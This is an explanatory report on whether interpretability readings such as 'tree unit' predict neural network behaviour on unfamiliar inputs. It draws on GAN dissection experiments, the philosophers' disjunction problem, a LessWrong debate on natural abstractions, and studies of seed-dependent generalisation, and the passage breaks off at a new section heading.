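# Does knowing what a model seems to detect predict how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs?

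## What does it mean to say that a model detects trees?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on many examples, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. Because nobody chooses those numbers individually, people have to study a trained network to find out what it does. They often summarise what they observe in a short description, such as "this network recognises cows" or "this part of it responds to trees". This report calls such a description a reading. People also use readings to predict behaviour, so someone who accepts "responds to trees" expects a response to the next tree. The observations usually come from inputs like those in training, but the prediction may concern very different inputs.

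### One photograph inside a network

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A photograph of a ski resort, for example, enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Thirteen layers then process it in turn, each computing new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last of these layers has 512 units. Each unit applies one learned filter at every point of a 14 by 14 grid laid over the picture, which produces 196 activations, high where the filter matches and low elsewhere. Three further layers turn the activations of all 512 units into one score for each kind of scene, and the kind with the highest score is the network's answer.

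Where does a name like "tree unit" come from? For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across many images. They marked the regions above that level and compared them with regions where a separate program had located each of 1,825 visual concepts. The comparison divides the area that both regions share by the area that either one covers. Whichever concept scores highest gives the unit its name, so the name is the best match on a fixed list, and the match can be loose. A unit named "airplane" scored 9.0%. (The program that located the concepts was itself rough, which holds such scores down.)

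Besides single units, researchers can look for detectors in directions and probes. A direction is a weighted combination of units treated as one signal, such as 0.6 times one unit plus 0.3 times another. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept they choose. To train one for trees, they collect activations from photographs with and without trees, then fit the weights that best separate the two groups. A linear probe is therefore a direction with a threshold. A unit, direction, probe or whole classifier counts as a detector once somebody takes its output as a sign that some category is present.

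### The question stated exactly

Let x be an input and s(x) the detector's score for it; for a unit, this could be its highest activation anywhere in the picture. Choose a threshold t, and let f(x) = 1 if s(x) is above t and 0 otherwise. Let R(x) = 1 if a person applying the reading would say yes to x, and 0 if that person would say no. Let P be the population of inputs from which the training data came, and Q some other population. Inputs from P are in-distribution and inputs from Q are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The agreement between detector and reading on P is

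A(P) = probability that f(x) = R(x), for x drawn from P,

and A(Q) is the same quantity for Q. If A(P) is close to 1, how large is A(Q)?

Agreement on P limits disagreement on Q when the two distributions are similar enough. If detector and reading disagree on a fraction e of P, and no input is more than w times as likely under Q as under P, then they disagree on at most w times e of Q. With e at 1% and w at 5, disagreement on Q cannot exceed 5%. But w can be very large when Q consists mostly of inputs that are rare in P. For example, if leafless trees make up 0.5% of P, a detector that misses all of them loses only half a percentage point of agreement on P, but it is wrong every time if Q consists of winter photographs of bare trees. If Q contains inputs that P never produces, no finite w exists, and A(P) does not limit how often detector and reading disagree on those inputs. If Q contains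 only such inputs, A(Q) can be anything, including zero, however high A(P) is. Confidence in the reading on such inputs has to rest on something other than the agreement score, such as knowledge of how the network learned or of what it computes.

Plain agreement also overstates how well detectors of rare things work. If trees appear in 5% of photographs, a detector that never fires agrees with "trees" 95% of the time. Bau and colleagues therefore reported balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without the object, so that guessing scores 50%. They tested their airplane unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs separate from the network's training set, and a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation reached 85.6%. The unit thus succeeded on a second population, although the training labels had not included airplanes. But ImageNet's airliners and warplanes presumably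 appear against much the same skies and runways as in the training photographs, so the result is little evidence of how the unit would respond to an airplane in a living room.

### Three claims in one sentence

"It detects trees" can mean that the model's output is associated with trees on P, which a suitably balanced A(P) measures. It can also mean that trees cause the output, so that adding a tree to a picture and changing nothing else raises the score. Or it can mean that only trees would cause the output, on any input. Only this third claim supports a forecast for every Q.

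A trigger is any property of the input that raises the detector's output, whether or not the reading mentions it. The table shows how three invented detectors, each with one trigger, respond to four pictures.

| Trigger | Leafy tree in a park | Leafless tree in a field | Green car in a garage | Tree painted on a bedroom wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large green areas | fires | silent | fires | fires |
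| Branching outlines | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| Outdoor scenes | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| *The reading "a tree is present"* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* | *no* |

If P consists mostly of parks, gardens and interiors, all three detectors tend to fire when a tree is present, so the claim of association holds for each. The green detector also meets the causal claim, at least for trees in leaf, because adding one to a grey street adds green. It fails the exclusive claim on the other three pictures because it misses the bare tree and fires at the car and the tree painted on a wall. The branching detector fails only on the painted tree, and that may be a fault in the reading, since somebody who meant "a tree or a likeness of one" would also have answered yes. We can call a detector wrong on Q only if the reading is definite enough to determine the right answer there.

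The outdoor detector behaves as the reading "it detects trees" predicts on every picture in the table, although trees have no effect on it. It still fires when the tree is removed from the field. It would also fire on an empty beach, but not on a potted fig in an office, so either picture would show that the reading is wrong. Unusual pictures test a reading like this only if they separate trees from the feature that triggers the detector, and the person choosing the pictures may not have thought of that feature.

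The word "cause" hides a further trap. Bau and colleagues asked whether a unit that activates on trees is "a spurious correlation" or plays a causal role in the network, and they answered by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Forcing four units to zero, those named for snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. So the units do matter to the network's answer. But that is a cause running from the unit forward to the answer, and the causal claim about trees concerns the earlier link, from the tree in the picture to the unit. A network could lean heavily on a "tree unit" that responds to greenness. (In image generators, where a unit acts before any picture exists, the causal question takes another form.)

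### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Some unfamiliar inputs combine familiar features in new ways. A cow on a beach is one example, if the classifier's training data included beaches but showed cows only on grass. Grass is then a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the intended category in the training data but isn't part of it. Inputs like this, including the green car, are the natural test of a reading because they separate properties that occur together in P.

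Other inputs contain features that were absent from training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. They argue that it may confidently label the airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture happens to contain features that distinguish the two. The classifier returns an answer even though its training didn't determine how an airplane should affect the score.

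Some inputs come from a deliberate search. Bau and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to look for a tiny change to a photograph of a ski resort that would make the network classify it as a bedroom. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, so every human reading gave the same answer as before. But activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas at places where the picture showed none of these. The earlier averages over P or Q measure how common disagreements are, but a search only has to find one, and some disagreements remain even when agreement is 99.99%.

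### The frog and the disjunction problem

Neuroscientists had already met this difficulty in animals. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects that entered their part of the visual field. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, these fibres did not respond. They responded when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also reported that a frog will leap at any small moving object, but will starve if the food around it does not move.

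The experimenters' reason for using such names applies to networks with little change. A full account of a fibre would have to list its response to every pattern of light, which they judged hardly possible. They preferred to describe cells "in terms of whatever quality they seem to detect", and they named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most. Such a name identifies the most effective trigger among those they tried, but not what else would excite the fibres.

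When a frog snaps at a pellet, it may be mistaking the pellet for a bug, or it may be correctly detecting a small dark moving thing. Philosophers face this question whenever they try to explain how a brain state can be about something. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. But suppose, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, that a scrap of crumpled paper blowing down the street causes someone's "cat" state. The theory then implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the response no longer counts as an error. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's theory, pairs the problem that some things other than cats cause the "cat" state with the opposite problem that some cats fail to cause it. The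 green car and the leafless tree are examples of these two problems.

One reply is that only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, determine what a mental state means. A fox seen in fog is then not part of the meaning of "dog". Fodor objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, that even if the state means dog in good light, this doesn't explain why it should still mean dog in bad light. This is very nearly the question about detectors, with P as normal conditions and Q as all others.

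Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked to function instead. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it indicates something only if it is strictly reliable under given local conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor, even though the bell works as before. Because the bell's function is to indicate visitors, a ring with nobody there is supposed to count as a false alarm. For Millikan, a signal's meaning depends on what had to be true for the system that uses it to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve that system. Snapping fed frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her account the frog's signal means frog food, and a signal triggered by a pellet is a mistake.

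The answer is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the rival hypothesis that selection favoured frogs for locating black dots, which got them fed because flies look like black dots. Fodor held that selection cannot settle which of two descriptions is right when both pick out the same things. Shapiro (1992) replies in *Darwin and Disjunction* that a state solves an evolutionary problem only under particular descriptions, so the choice of description matters. The parts of an artificial network may not have functions at all. One reader raised this doubt in a comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong that applies the philosophers' problem to neural networks. The reader objected that training may put no pressure on any single component, since a network could recognise objects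 perfectly with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine" if it had enough of them, suitably arranged.

Even if we knew a state's function, that would not settle how the system will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Millikan herself separates the properties that a state represents from the properties that cause it. An example by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much the two can differ. The kimu are imaginary animals with an inherited brain state that is triggered by red things. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection preserved the state because it led the kimu to snorf-free ground, so on Millikan's theory that is what the state means. But the kimu would still walk straight to a red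 flag in a crowd of snorf, because red is what triggers the state.

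## What did the experiments on tree units in image generators show?

The tree units that people in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their users intend) argued about in 2020 belong to the generators of generative adversarial networks, or GANs. These generators produce pictures and don't receive any as input, so an experimenter can't test the units by showing them a picture, as one could test the kimu by showing it a red flag.

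A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator is trained to tell generated pictures from real photographs, and the generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Neither network receives labels for what the photographs contain. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a generator trained on photographs of churches nonetheless has parts that correspond to trees or doors, and whether those parts cause the trees and doors in its pictures.

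### From an activation map to the name "tree"

The church generator starts from 512 random numbers and builds a picture of 256 by 256 pixels in 15 layers. Its fourth layer has 512 units, each producing an 8 by 8 grid of activations, so each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

Bau and colleagues named these units much as they named those of the scene classifier, except that they compared each unit with the picture the generator had just produced. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the unit was above a threshold. A segmentation model, the kind of program that located concepts in the classifier study, marked the tree pixels. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each pairing of unit and category, rather than using a fixed 1% level. For trees, they used other pictures to find the threshold at which knowing whether the unit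 was above it gave the most information about whether a pixel was part of a tree.

Let M be the set of pixels that the unit marks and S the set that the segmentation model marks. The score is the same ratio that gave the airplane unit its 9.0%, called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = E|M ∩ S| / E|M ∪ S|,

where the bars count pixels and E is the average over many generated pictures. Take two small pictures of 100 squares each. In one, trees cover 30 squares and the unit marks 24, of which 18 are tree, so the union is 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. The other has a lawn and no trees, and the unit marks 9 squares of lawn. The score for the pair is 18 / (36 + 9) = 0.40.

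Bau and colleagues illustrated the method with a unit that matched tables in a dining-room generator, with an IoU of 0.34, and one that matched sofas in a living-room generator, with an IoU of 0.29. They presented both as good matches. They required only an IoU above 0.05 and correct classification of more than 75% of pixels to count a unit as matching a category. If the two regions being compared have equal areas, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of each overlaps the other, and an IoU of 0.05 means that less than a tenth does.

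Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement. An 8 by 8 map cannot follow the outline of a sofa, even when enlarged. The segmentation model also makes many mistakes, and Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that its average IoU on objects is only 23.4%. But the score does not show where the unit and the category disagree. A unit that marks half of every table and nothing else scores 0.5. A unit that marks all of every round table and nothing else gets the same score if round and square tables take up equal area, but only the first unit would be useful on a new square table.

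A high score does not rule out other interpretations of what a unit detects either. Suppose a set of church pictures contains 300 squares of green trees and 100 squares of green lawn. A unit that marks everything green, and nothing else, would score 300/400 = 0.75 for "tree", more than twice the table unit's score. For tables, Bau and colleagues had some evidence against such a simple trigger, because the matched tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint and had nothing obvious in common except being tables. They also described one unit in the church generator as locating trees of diverse appearance, but trees that look very different can still all be green.

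The list of possible names also matters. In 2018 it contained objects, parts of objects and materials, so a unit that tracked the colour green could not have been named "green". The 2020 list added 11 colours. But for that year's tree experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked units only by their overlap with trees, and a unit can rank high even if it overlaps better with something else.

People also read units differently from the automatic method. Bau and colleagues showed paid workers the pictures that most strongly activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed on one word. The automatic method labeled 154 of these units, matching the workers' word for 104, and most raters accepted 149 of its labels. The five labels that most raters did not accept included one for a unit that people had called "sofa" after seeing its top 20 pictures.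 Over a sample of 1,000 pictures, the unit coincided mostly with ceilings, so the reading "sofa" failed even on the generator's ordinary output.

### Switching units off and on

A unit can coincide with trees without contributing to them, so Bau and colleagues intervened. To ablate a set of units at some place on the grid, they set the units' activations there to zero. To insert the set, they raised those activations to a constant, namely each unit's average activation at places where the category was present. They left all other activations alone and let the remaining layers complete the picture. The average causal effect of the set on trees is

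ACE = E[s(inserted)] − E[s(ablated)],

where s is 1 at a place that the segmentation model marks as tree and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over pictures and places. If trees normally cover 20% of places, and cover 50% after insertion and 8% after ablation, the effect is 0.42. Bau and colleagues divided this by the category's normal frequency, here 0.20, so that they could compare rare categories with common ones. The result is 2.1. Because the formula combines the two interventions, a set that adds trees when switched on but removes none when switched off would still have a raw effect of 0.30.

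Objects usually depended on more than one unit, and there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test one by one. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1, adjusted all the strengths together to increase the effect on the chosen category, and kept the 20 strongest units. The procedure included a penalty to keep the total strength small, but no penalty for side effects, such as a set of tree units also controlling the colour of lawns.

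In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units for people removed most of the people, and the same was true of curtains and windows. Ablating 20 units for tables or chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. In some other kinds of room, ablating the window units left paintings where windows had been. Bau and colleagues suggested that objects are hard to remove when a scene always contains them, as a conference room always contains chairs.

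In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units in the fourth layer of the church generator that overlapped most with trees. The number of tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had hidden part of one, the new picture showed walls and windows.

This is good evidence that the units help to produce trees. It also counts against the simplest version of the greenness reading, because removing only the green from a picture would leave grey trees in front of the buildings. But the units could still contribute vegetation in general, with later layers determining whether it becomes a tree, a hedge or a lawn. Buildings aren't vegetation, so the fact that they remained doesn't test this possibility. 46.7% of the tree pixels also remained, so other parts of the network must produce trees too.

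### A door that would not appear

The same generator had units that overlapped with doors. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 of them on at a place where the picture showed a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window. They repeated the intervention with the same units at every place on the grid in 10,000 pictures and found it nearly impossible to add a door to trees or sky.

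In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) changed the fourth layer to add a door and traced the effect through the later layers. The effect grew and peaked at the twelfth layer, but it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, even though the change was the same. Later layers can therefore cancel a door where it does not fit. How they do so remained an open question.

Anyone who had relied on the units' name would have predicted a door in the tree. None appeared, which was good for the picture, since a door there would have spoiled it, but the reading "these units make doors" failed. It failed in an unfamiliar case, because the generator presumably almost never produces strong door activations in the middle of a tree on its own.

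### Why these tests involved no unfamiliar pictures

A unit in an image generator acts before the picture exists, so it cannot be responding to the picture. Bau and colleagues made this point in 2020 about a unit that activates where lamp shades will appear, writing that "it is not detecting objects in the image". The tree units likewise help to paint trees, and their activation depends on the random numbers the generator starts from and on the earlier layers, not on any photograph of a tree.

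We can still use such a unit to predict what the picture will contain. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues tested whether the peak activation of a unit that matched windows predicted a large window, one covering more than 5% of the picture. On 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without, a simple activation threshold was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pictures had a large window even though the unit was inactive, so other units can presumably produce windows too.

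The experiments measured agreement on one population of pictures, the generator's usual output, and added some interventions on it. They did not measure how the tree units behave on any other pictures, the way the ImageNet test did for the airplane unit, because the tree units don't take pictures as input.

The segmentation model, however, was given unfamiliar pictures, and it handled them badly. An older kind of GAN produced distorted bedrooms, and the model's output led to labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building" for some of the generator's units. Bau and colleagues removed many of these labels by leaving out units when the pictures that activated them most strongly looked unrealistic. This is sensible for studying a good generator, but it means the method works best when the pictures resemble ordinary photographs.

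### "Or at least green things"

John Wentworth's LessWrong essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) used trees as its main example of a concept that a network learns without being taught it. Wentworth argued that a complete molecular simulation of a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but that finding the trees in it would be hard. Finding them in some neural networks seemed easy, because the activation of a single neuron, channel or direction corresponded to trees. He illustrated this with pictures from a GAN. He attributed it to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a category that many different learners arrive at because it summarises what matters for prediction, and he hoped that human values might be as easy to find.

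The experiments only partly support this use of the example. Sixty-five units of the living-room generator matched sofas, and removing 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels in place, so "one neuron" is an overstatement. A direction that combines several units is more plausible, but the unit experiments did not test for one.

Donald Hobson replied in a comment that the network recognises trees "or at least green things", and pointed out that the grass looked brown in the picture with few trees. If the units detect either greenness or vegetation, grass should be brown or missing when they are low. The published scores did not rule out that the units detect greenness, but Hobson's evidence for this was thin because it came from one picture. Dry grass and sparse trees may also occur together in the photographs, in which case a generator would reproduce the combination whatever the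 units detected. Hobson applied the same worry to human values, which he thought could have many correlates in the training data.

Wentworth answered that the examples came from an adversarial network. If the generator represented a tree as just "green things", he wrote, "the adversary should be quite capable of exploiting that". The argument has some force, because any regular difference between generated trees and real ones helps the discriminator, so training pushes the generator to remove it. This pressure may also affect the units. When the GAN's designers gave the discriminator statistics about whole batches of pictures, the number of kinds of object, part and material that Bau and colleagues could match to units rose by more than 40%.

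But the discriminator receives only finished pictures, not individual units. If one unit contributed green, another bark and a third the outline of a crown, together they could produce a convincing tree, and the discriminator would have no basis for rejecting it. Training against the discriminator also corrects errors only in scenes like those in the training data. A church generator could represent "tree" in a way that fails only for a green car in a garage, and training would not correct this if the generator never produced such a scene.

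The discriminator also misses some differences between generated pictures and photographs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared 10,000 of each and found that the church generator devotes far fewer pixels to people, cars and fences than the photographs do. A discriminator could in principle have used this shortage to identify generated pictures, but the shortage persisted through training. However, the generator left difficult objects out rather than painting them badly, so the objects that do appear may well be under strong pressure to look right, which is more favorable to Wentworth's view.

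Hobson then clarified that he doubted only the single unit the researchers had selected. He agreed that a network that produces good pictures must contain the concept of a tree somewhere, perhaps in a complicated and indirect form. This answers the argument about the adversary, which supports a conclusion about the whole generator rather than any one part of it. *GAN Dissection* had drawn the same distinction two years earlier. A layer that determines the whole picture must contain the information that a tree is present, so the open question is how the layer encodes it.

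Wentworth conceded that the embedding might not be simple: "Yeah, that's plausible." This mattered because his argument had started from the apparent ease of finding trees in a network. He also conceded more than Hobson's point required, because a fixed combination of many units may represent trees even when a single unit does not.

Xu and Zheng (2021) later found such combinations in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*. They enlarged the activations of every layer except the last to the size of the picture, so that each pixel had a list of numbers, one for each unit. They then fitted one set of weights for each category and assigned each pixel to the category with the highest weighted sum. On new pictures from a church generator of the kind that Bau and colleagues had studied, the IoU with a segmentation model's labels was about 45% for trees and 34% for grass. On a more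 recent generator, StyleGAN2, it was 76% for trees and 42% for grass. More complicated, nonlinear methods did only slightly better.

A sum that tracked only greenness could not separate trees from grass, so these results favour Wentworth's original view that the network encodes trees fairly simply. They do not support the claim that the single unit detects trees. They also do not rule out other shortcuts, because grass in pictures of churches tends to be along the bottom, with trees higher up. A weighted sum that combined green with height in the picture might work on churches but fail on a lawn that slopes up a hillside. Xu and Zheng note that their extractors cannot take real photographs as input.

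During the exchange, Wentworth also wrote that he did not expect unfamiliar inputs to be a problem for identifying natural abstractions. Neither the unit experiments nor the later ones test this prediction.

### What would have decided it

An experiment on the generator's own pictures could have settled Hobson's narrower question, because the three readings predict different results. Bau and colleagues had the generator and could switch off the units. They would have needed to find generated pictures with trees but no greenness, or greenness but no trees, and record what disappeared from each when the units were off.

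| In the picture before ablation | If the units contribute trees | If they contribute green vegetation | If they contribute green colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree in summer leaf | disappears | disappears | stays, but loses its green |
| Bare tree in winter | disappears | stays | stays |
| Green lawn | stays | disappears | turns brown or grey |
| Green copper roof | stays | stays | changes colour |

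The bare tree and the lawn matter most, because "trees" and "green vegetation" give opposite predictions for both. Since Hobson asked about a single unit, the test would have to ablate units one at a time as well as in a group of 20. A group might contain some units for foliage and others for trunks, which together could pass as tree units. People would have to judge at least some of the pictures, because the segmentation model often errs. Ablation is only partly effective, so it would usually reduce what appears in the pictures by varying amounts rather than remove it completely. Still, if ablating a unit reduced lawns as much as bare trees, it would be wrong to call it a "tree unit".

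Testing the units on unfamiliar photographs is harder, because a generator doesn't take photographs as input. Bau and colleagues came closest in 2019 with a method that works backwards from a photograph. A second network estimates which early-layer activations would have produced it, and a search then adjusts them until the later layers reproduce the photograph as closely as possible. The method reproduces the generator's own pictures almost perfectly. With unrelated photographs, the results took on features of the training images. The church generator made indoor scenes look like outdoor ones, and a bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

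One could measure the tree units' activations during such a reconstruction, but they would be hard to interpret. If the activations were high for a photograph of a green car, that could mean that the units track green. It could also mean that the church generator, which tends to leave cars out, can reproduce a patch of green only by generating foliage.

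## Why might a detector's category match ours, and why might it not?

Hobson's doubt about the tree units is based on an argument about training data, and Wentworth's confidence is based on one about learners. Both arguments have a precise form and some experimental support.

### Two rules that differ on one picture in a hundred

Suppose the rules "has a trunk and branches" and "is green" give the same answer on every picture except those of leafless trees. These make up 1% of a detector's training images but 30% of the images it receives in use, perhaps because its makers collected photographs in summer and installed it in November. If a trunk and branches are what make something a tree, a detector that follows greenness is right on 99% of the training images but only 70% of the images it receives in use.

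Suppose the makers check the detector on 100 new images like those in training. Each image has a 1% chance of showing a leafless tree, so the chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the check can't distinguish between the two rules. To bring that chance below 5%, the makers would need 299 images of this kind, but only nine from the place of use. Even if the 100 images include leafless trees, the makers will most likely see only one or two errors, which are easy to blame on blurred photographs.

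*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a general definition that fits this case. It splits the input into two parts. Within a category, the first part has the same distribution in training and in use, but the second part's distribution changes. A model that relies on the second part is vulnerable to that change. If half the pictures in each population show trees, the share of trees that are green falls from 98% in training to 40% in use, but all of them still have branches.

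One remedy is to score each combination of category and cue separately. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls each combination a group and judges a classifier by its accuracy on the worst group. The greenness detector would score 0% on leafless trees, however well it did overall. But its makers would have to think of leaves beforehand and have enough pictures of bare trees. In all but one of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups had only two samples each. The researchers used held-out images to choose between versions of a model, and the chosen versions did much better on those images than on the final test. They suggest that a version can classify both samples correctly by luck. A version that guesses between two answers has a 25% chance of getting both right, and if 20 versions guess independently,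 there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will.

### How far agreement can fall

The limit on disagreement given earlier, w times e, follows from a short sum. Let D be the set of inputs on which detector and reading disagree, and let w be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), known as the density ratio. Then Q(x) is at most w × P(x) for every input x. Adding this up over all the inputs in D gives

Q(D) ≤ w × P(D).

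In the example, each picture of a leafless tree is 30 times as likely in use as in training, so w is 30 and the bound is 30 × 1% = 30%. The detector reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible from w and P(D) alone.

When Q contains some inputs that P never produces, we can still apply the bound to the rest of Q, but we have to add the new inputs' full share of Q. A new camera can make that share 100%. If it alters every pixel slightly, strictly speaking none of its pictures could have come from the old camera, even though a person would notice little difference.

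The theory of domain adaptation, which concerns learning from one population in order to perform well on another, offers a more forgiving bound. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published its best-known result, which ignores any difference between P and Q that no available rule would react to. Let H be the set of rules that training could return. For every pair of rules in H, compare how often they disagree on P with how often they disagree on Q, and let g be the largest difference between the two rates. Let λ be the smallest total error, on P plus on Q, that any single rule in H achieves. Then every rule in H satisfies

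error on Q ≤ error on P + g + λ.

If H contains only the two tree rules, g is 30% − 1% = 29%, and λ is zero because the rule about trunks and branches makes no errors on either population. The bound for the greenness detector is 1% + 29% + 0 = 30%, which is again exactly right. Estimating g requires no labels, since it depends only on whether rules disagree with each other. But a deep network can implement so many rules that some two of them will usually agree on P and differ almost everywhere on Q, which pushes g towards 100% and makes the bound useless. Estimating λ also requires labels from Q. The theory is therefore of little use unless something narrows the set of rules that training is likely to return.

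### Runs that agree on familiar inputs and differ elsewhere

Researchers can test whether training produces different rules by repeating it with a new random seed, the number that controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this 100 times with BERT, an early language model, training each copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

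McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences that separate grammar from word overlap. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentence. The seed presumably mattered most where the training sentences did little to favor one rule over the other.

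The copies that used grammar and the copies that used word overlap also seem to be separate solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that compared their weights and found the two groups in different basins of the loss landscape. If the weights of a copy in one group are gradually changed into those of a copy in the other, the model makes more errors partway through.

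In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from P. They distinguish this from structural failure, where the training data favour the spurious cue so strongly that the right rule would score worse. The tree example is close to underspecification because the right rule scores only one point better on P.

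D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Average accuracy fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. For the kinds of object found in both collections, two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet were almost identical, at about 26%, so comparing scores would not have revealed most of this disagreement. Some of the disagreement is due to the low accuracy, because two classifiers can give different wrong answers to the same picture.

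The same group trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of the copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities. For a fifth type, absent from training, these two copies differed quite a bit in how their probabilities compared with the true rates of disease. The test set for this camera had only 287 images, but sampling error would not easily explain the extra variation between copies.

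Sampling error accounts for part of the spread in many such experiments. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a thousand training runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on unlimited data from the same population. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread there came from real differences between runs. Sampling error of this size cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%.

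*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small language models that turn statements into questions. A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for "the man can swim", but only the second gives good English for "the man who is tall can swim". Across 80 seeds and several mixtures of training data, most models scored either near 0% or near 100% on sentences that separate the rules. An average of 70% could mean that seven models in ten always use the right rule, or that every model is right 70% of the time. The second was roughly the result for three-layer models on one of the mixtures. Six-layer models trained on the same mixture were each more consistent, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

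The problem persists in much larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times from identical weights, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The recogniser's language component alone had two billion parameters. The share of words that the six versions got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech recordings, where the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. Increasing the audiobook data from 100 to 460 hours, all of it clean speech, made the gap in error rates between groups of speakers vary more from run to run. A further increase to 960 hours, which added more varied recordings, reduced this variation on most measures, but Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

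*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) suggests that training several versions of a model with different random seeds and keeping the one that does best on an unusual test works only sometimes. The researchers measured, on two test sets, how often they could prove that tiny changes to the input would not alter a network's answer. The correlation between the two sets was never below 96.6% for networks that read handwritten digits, but it fell as low as 31.1% for networks that classified images of frost on Mars. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another once they allow for differences between seeds.

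Estimating accuracy on Q from unlabelled inputs does not solve the problem either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for doing this and found that they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations. On subpopulations without such correlations, predicted and true rankings agreed fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The tree example suggests a reason for the failures. A greenness detector rejects a bare tree as confidently as it rejects a brick wall, so nothing in its output indicates the error.

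### Why useful categories might win

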